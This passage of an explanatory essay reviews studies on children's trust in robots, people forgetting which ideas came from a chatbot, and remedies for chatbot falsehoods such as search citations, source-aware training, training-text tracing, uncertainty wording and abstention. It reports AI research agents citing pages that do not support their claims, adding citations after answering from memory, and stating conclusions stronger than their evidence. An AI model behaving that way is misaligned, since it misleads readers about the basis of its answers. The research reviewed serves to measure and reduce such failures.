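In *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (2024), Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed online videos of a robot and a person to 111 children aged three to six, who then chose between the names the two gave for new objects. If only one had named familiar objects correctly, the children preferred that one's names. If both had been accurate, the children favoured the robot.

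In Singapore, younger children were more forgiving of a person who made mistakes, while children in the online study favoured a robot that had made none. A child could have both preferences, by finding robots interesting but giving up on them sooner when they are wrong.

The methods also measure different things. A child who meets only one informant can accept everything it says, so equal trust in an accurate robot and an accurate person may hide a slight preference. Making the child choose between them will reveal it. For example, a child who finds the robot a little more appealing would accept nine out of ten new names from either informant on its own, but might pick the robot every time she has to choose.

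Age may also explain some of the difference, because the online study included six-year-olds and its main result combines all the ages. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) used informants who gestured instead of speaking. Three-year-olds noticed which informant was accurate but hesitated to follow an accurate robot over an inaccurate person, while five-year-olds followed the accurate robot. This fits the finding from Singapore that younger children give people more leeway.

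Children's preference for robots may also fade. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* notes that robots are a novelty to most children, and that videos may not capture how a child would react to a robot in the room.

The robots in these studies made mistakes about objects that every child could name. A chatbot would rarely call a brush a plate, and its errors are more likely to concern things the child asks about because she doesn't know them. This difference could matter more than the chatbot's lack of a body. She could have friendly conversations with it for a long time, and often see that it was right, without ever catching an error. The robot experiments show that children can trust a machine less after it makes errors, but they don't show whether children would notice a chatbot's errors or remember them after months of use.

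### Whose idea was it?

People who distrust a chatbot can still lose track of what it told them. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 adults come up with short solutions to problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and then write a sentence about each. A chatbot helped with half of the ideas and half of the sentences. When it helped with an idea, participants had to copy its text and could edit it only by deleting parts, so the idea came from the AI.

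About a week later, the participants saw their sentences again, mixed with new ones. They had to say which ones they had worked on, and whether the idea and the wording were their own or came with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed there would be a memory test. The table gives the estimated chance of a correct answer about each source.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
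|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Person | 38% | 79% |
| Person | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

People were worst at remembering whose idea it was when they had put an AI's idea into their own words, and were right less than half the time. They nearly always remembered the solution, so they must usually have claimed the idea as their own.

A statistical model of the answers helps explain why. When people recognised a solution, they remembered the source of the idea with a probability *s* of about 0.39. Otherwise they guessed, and said "AI" with a probability *g* of about 0.43. The chance of correctly crediting an idea to the AI should then be:

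s + (1 − s) × g = 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43 ≈ 0.65

This figure is an average. It was far lower when people had written the sentence themselves and higher when the AI had written it. People probably used the sentence as a clue to whose idea it was, since the test showed them the sentence but not the original idea, and 58 percent mentioned style or wording as a possible help in deciding. Someone who recognised her own writing could easily conclude, wrongly, that the idea was hers too, which is a failure of source monitoring.

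When people had written up an AI's idea themselves, their confidence about where the idea came from averaged 80 out of 100, and it was hardly any higher when they were right than when they were wrong. They also "remembered" working on 39 percent of the unfamiliar solutions to problems they had tackled, even though each solution contained a distinctive name, such as "AquaClean" for a kind of genetically modified kelp.

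### How a model's error becomes a person's belief

Zindulka and colleagues tested ideas, not false facts, but the same confusion could turn a model's error into a person's unsourced belief. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when a local bridge opened. The model invents a year, and she writes a sentence for a newsletter that includes it. The sentence combines the AI's content with her wording, as in the condition that people remembered worst. A few weeks later, she may believe she looked the year up properly or has always known it. People in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments made a similar mistake about trivia they had read earlier in the same session.

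Even if she distrusted chatbots when she read the answer, her distrust could fade while she still remembered the year, as the Yale students' distrust of *Pravda* seems to have faded.

Her neighbours then hear the year from someone they know, who sincerely vouches for it. They have more reason to believe her than to believe a chatbot, because she has a reputation to protect and they can ask her how she knows. But if she has forgotten where she got the year, her answer will mislead them about its source. If the newsletter is posted online, a later model could also learn the year from it in pretraining, this time from a human source.

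Each step is plausible, but the evidence comes from separate experiments and doesn't show how often a chatbot's false answer becomes a settled belief. Costello and colleagues found that corrections can undo the effect of a misleading conversation, which suggests that such beliefs need not be permanent. But the woman would need a correction about the bridge. A news report that chatbots invent dates would not help her if she thought she had found this date herself.

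## What would give a model's statements a source?

The woman who asked when a local bridge opened got an invented year and nothing to check it against. The chatbot could have given her a source by searching the web and linking to a page about the bridge. It could have pointed to training text that mentions the bridge, which would at least have been a clue to a source. It could also have told her how unsure it was, or declined to give a year.

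### Searching and citing

In a chatbot that can search, the model first decides whether a question needs a search. If it does, the model writes one or more short queries, a search engine returns pages, and software adds their text to the prompt. The model then writes an answer with links beside its claims. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied these steps in conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3 searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Searching usually helped. When they turned search off for the prompts on which GPT-5.3 had chosen to use it, the factual quality of its answers fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5. But Claude's answers were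 slightly more factual without search.

A search can find a poor page, as it did with the April Fool's bees, and models often use a bad source when they have no better one. Even a good page may not support the sentence that cites it. Amani and colleagues split the answers into single claims and had language models check each one against the pages. Only 30 to 46 percent of the claims were supported by the citation next to them. Many others had support elsewhere, sometimes in pages that the search had found but the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any page, and these were also the least factual. Only 1 or 2 percent of the links were invented.

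*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. For each of the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right subject. But the page supported the claim in only 39 percent of cases for the worst model, GPT-5 Mini, and 77 percent for the best, Claude Opus 4.5. When the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

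This test was strict because a citation at the end of a passage had to support every uncited sentence before it, and a claim failed if the judging model was uncertain. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another test, in which citation accuracy was 78 percent for OpenAI's research agent and 94 percent for Claude with search. The figures therefore depend heavily on how researchers count. In the stricter test, a working link to a relevant page was only weak evidence that the page supported the claim.

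Combining many pages into one report can also create new blends. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, looked for conclusions stronger than the cited evidence as a whole. One report concluded that one method of generating images was more promising than its main rival. Some of the cited papers supported this, but others showed that it held only under certain conditions. The researchers scored conclusions from 1 to 5 and treated a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. Depending on the question set, 25 to 27 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored that high, as did 45 to 54 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's and 85 to 93 percent of Gemini Deep Research's. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited.

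### Citations added after the answer

A model may also answer from its weights and then look for a page to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) therefore distinguishes a correct citation, which supports the claim, from a faithful one, which the model also used to produce the claim. A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a page containing that fact without having relied on the page.

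In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

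On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15 percent of citations moved to the altered passage in this way. This happened about as often with three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The experiment shows that a few matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but it is less direct evidence that the model wrote its answer first.

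*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested where models' answers came from by changing a fact, such as a date, everywhere it appeared in the passages the models were given. A model that gave the false date had used the passages, while one that gave the original date had used its memory. Across six small models, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of claims came from memory. In the four larger models, at least 89 percent of these remembered claims still carried a citation, although the passages no longer contained the original date. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at detecting the remembered claims.

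In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model in this study gave both the date in the passages and the date it had learned in training, and flagged the source as apparently wrong. That answer is more useful to a reader than either date alone.

Citations added afterwards can still be useful. If the cited page supports the sentence, the reader has a source for it, even if the model didn't use that page to write it. But when the answer is already settled, the model may cite the one page that supports it and leave out the others.

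### Teaching a model to name its documents

Search gives the model new text to cite, but doesn't reveal where it learned what it already knows. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model store the source of each fact in its weights. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each combining facts about several invented people, and gave each document a code made from those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on these documents with the codes inserted. They then used half of the documents to train it to answer questions and name the right code, and tested it on the other half.

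A single code at the beginning or end of a document worked poorly, probably because the model linked it to the document as a whole rather than to each fact. When the code followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 percent of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3 percent of those answers, so it got both right on about 42 percent of all questions. When the codes were random numbers, it named the right document for 39.8 percent of its correct answers.

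Repeating the codes made the training text about 80 percent longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A single code at the end of each document could also work if the model recited the rest of the document before giving the code, but this made answers longer. The researchers also had to include several copies of each document with the sentences in different orders.

Each fact appeared in only one original document, so it had one right code. Real training text may contain thousands of documents that name Budapest as the capital of Hungary, and it is unclear which a model should cite.

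*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moved to real web pages, Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, with titles as the codes. Adding the title to the end of each document hardly worked. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were right. The researchers then generated practice material that asked for facts from a given title and for titles that supported given facts. This raised the share to 32.6 percent but required about seven times as much text as the original documents. GPT-4.1 scored 93 percent for accuracy on the same questions but cited none of the right papers. It was at a slight disadvantage, because the software let the trained models name only titles in the collection.

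Recognising a document turned out to be different from remembering which document a fact came from. Simply repeating the documents more often in training raised the model's success at naming a document from its full text from 27 to 75 percent, but its success at naming the source of its own answer fell from 8 to 6 percent.

If it becomes reliable, this method could expose sources that models don't currently reveal. Slocum and colleagues trained a model that credited its false belief about trading to the fictional Dr. Marconi because her name was in the synthetic documents. If the developers had added a code, it would have led to the documents themselves.

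### Matching an answer to training text

Developers can also leave the model alone and search its training text afterwards. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the OLMo models, whose training text the Allen Institute for AI has made public. The system searches 3.2 billion documents, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training text. It keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by relevance. An index sorted like a dictionary lets it find a phrase without scanning the whole collection, so tracing an answer takes about 4.5 seconds. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a training document containing those words and look up the web page it came from.

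Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer or supports it. The model may have learned the fact from other documents with different wording. The matching words may also mean something else in context. For example, the false claim "people use only 10 percent of their brains" appears word for word in the sentence "It is a myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains."

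A missing match is also hard to interpret, because the model may have paraphrased its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code breaks up the long matches, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first. Still, searching the training text would help explain DeepSeek-V3's answers about Kalai. If no document mentioned his birthday in any form, the model must have made the dates up. The search would have to cover every way of writing the date, and only DeepSeek could run it.

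### Reporting uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose that a model word its answers to match its uncertainty, which can keep right answers that would be lost if it abstained. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 60 percent confident in each of 100 answers. If it withholds them all, it avoids about 40 errors but loses about 60 right answers. If it gives them with a phrase such as "I think", the reader gets the right answers and knows to check. Yona and colleagues compare such a model to a doctor whom patients trust because she tells them whether she is giving a diagnosis or testing a hypothesis.

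Models can learn, to some extent, to express their uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, had models answer the same questions repeatedly, then added words such as "possibly" or "likely" to the answers according to how well they agreed. Training on these examples brought the models' wording much closer to their real uncertainty without making them less accurate.

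The examples go out of date if a model later comes to know a fact it has learned to express doubt about, because its doubt no longer matches what it knows. A model might also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of responding to its own uncertainty. Some people think users prefer decisive answers, but Yona and colleagues reply that a model can limit its doubt to the one date or line of code it is unsure of.

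### Training a model to abstain

Rewards can also teach a model to give no answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards. One copy gained a point for a right answer and lost a point for anything else, including "I don't know". The other had the same scoring, except that it scored zero for abstaining. The table shows average results per 100 questions across four tests.

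| Training and test | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining penalised, no documents | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| Abstaining not penalised, no documents | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Abstaining penalised, with documents | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Abstaining not penalised, with documents | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

With documents to read, the copy that could abstain without a penalty gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. But 30 percent of the answers it did give were wrong.

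The experiment also helps explain why models guess. The two copies differed only in whether a blank scored better than a wrong answer. The copy trained with blanks scoring no better than wrong answers almost stopped abstaining. For this model at least, the training rewards were enough to produce the habit of guessing.

The rewards are hard to set. According to *KARL* (2026), a fixed reward scheme can push a model into an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model learns to abstain before it has found the right answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut errors without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

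Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, got no clear gains from rewarding a 14-billion-parameter model in this way. They did better by training a separate checker to decide which of the model's answers to show. On trivia questions, the checker showed answers to 30.9 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for a filter based on the model's own confidence, and 14.5 percent of the answers shown were wrong, compared with 23.0 percent. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 right answers instead of 16, with between four and five errors either way, so the checker was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on a second set of questions, it scored worse than a program that never answered.

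### Which remedy reaches which falsehood?

The remedies differ in which of the three kinds of confident falsehood they can reach.

| Remedy | Repeated falsehood | Blended sources | No source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search with citations | Helps if the search finds a better page | Can show who wrote what, but may create new blends | Supplies the fact if someone has published it |
| Naming training documents | Could reveal a bad source | Could reveal the source of each part | May name a document that lacks the fact |
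| Matching training text | Finds the claim if the wording is similar | Finds the parts separately | A missing match is a weak warning |
| Reporting uncertainty | Little help if the model is sure | Helps if the model is unsure | Helps unless the model is sure of its guess |
| Abstaining | Little help if the model is sure | Helps, at the cost of some right answers | Helps, at the cost of some right answers |

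Claude's mistake about Andrej Karpathy shows how tracing a claim to documents can mislead when the claim blends information from several of them. A tool like OLMoTrace could find the paper's title in many documents and Karpathy's name in many others, which might make the false claim look well supported. Searching for the paper's author list would show that the claim is false.

Naming documents has a weakness when a claim has no source. Both groups of researchers restricted their models to codes or titles that existed. If such a model had to cite something for an invented birthday, it would name a real document, and only a reader who opened it would find that the birthday wasn't there.

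### Does every claim need a source?

Sally doesn't need to remember where she read that broccoli is healthy. It would be odd to hold a model to a stricter standard when it gives the capital of Hungary, provided its developers chose its training text carefully and it can detect when it is guessing.

Models would also use sources better if they could estimate their own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues argue that a model needs this estimate to decide when to search and how much weight to give a page that contradicts what it learned in training. Current models have some ability to decide when to search. In experiments by Amani and colleagues, all four models gave more factual answers to prompts they chose not to search for than to prompts they chose to search for.

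But a model that searches only when it is uncertain won't check a myth it is sure of, or a benefit rate that is a year out of date. For claims like these, someone has to decide in advance that the model should search even when it is confident. Rules that change, medicine doses and claims about who wrote what are obvious candidates, because errors in them are common or harmful and a good source usually exists.

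Readers also need sources for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence. If a web page is later corrected, a reader with the link can find the correction and change her mind, which she couldn't do if she knew only that the model was 95 percent sure. Sources matter most for claims that people will act on or repeat. If the woman had printed a link beside the year the bridge opened, her neighbours could have checked the year themselves.
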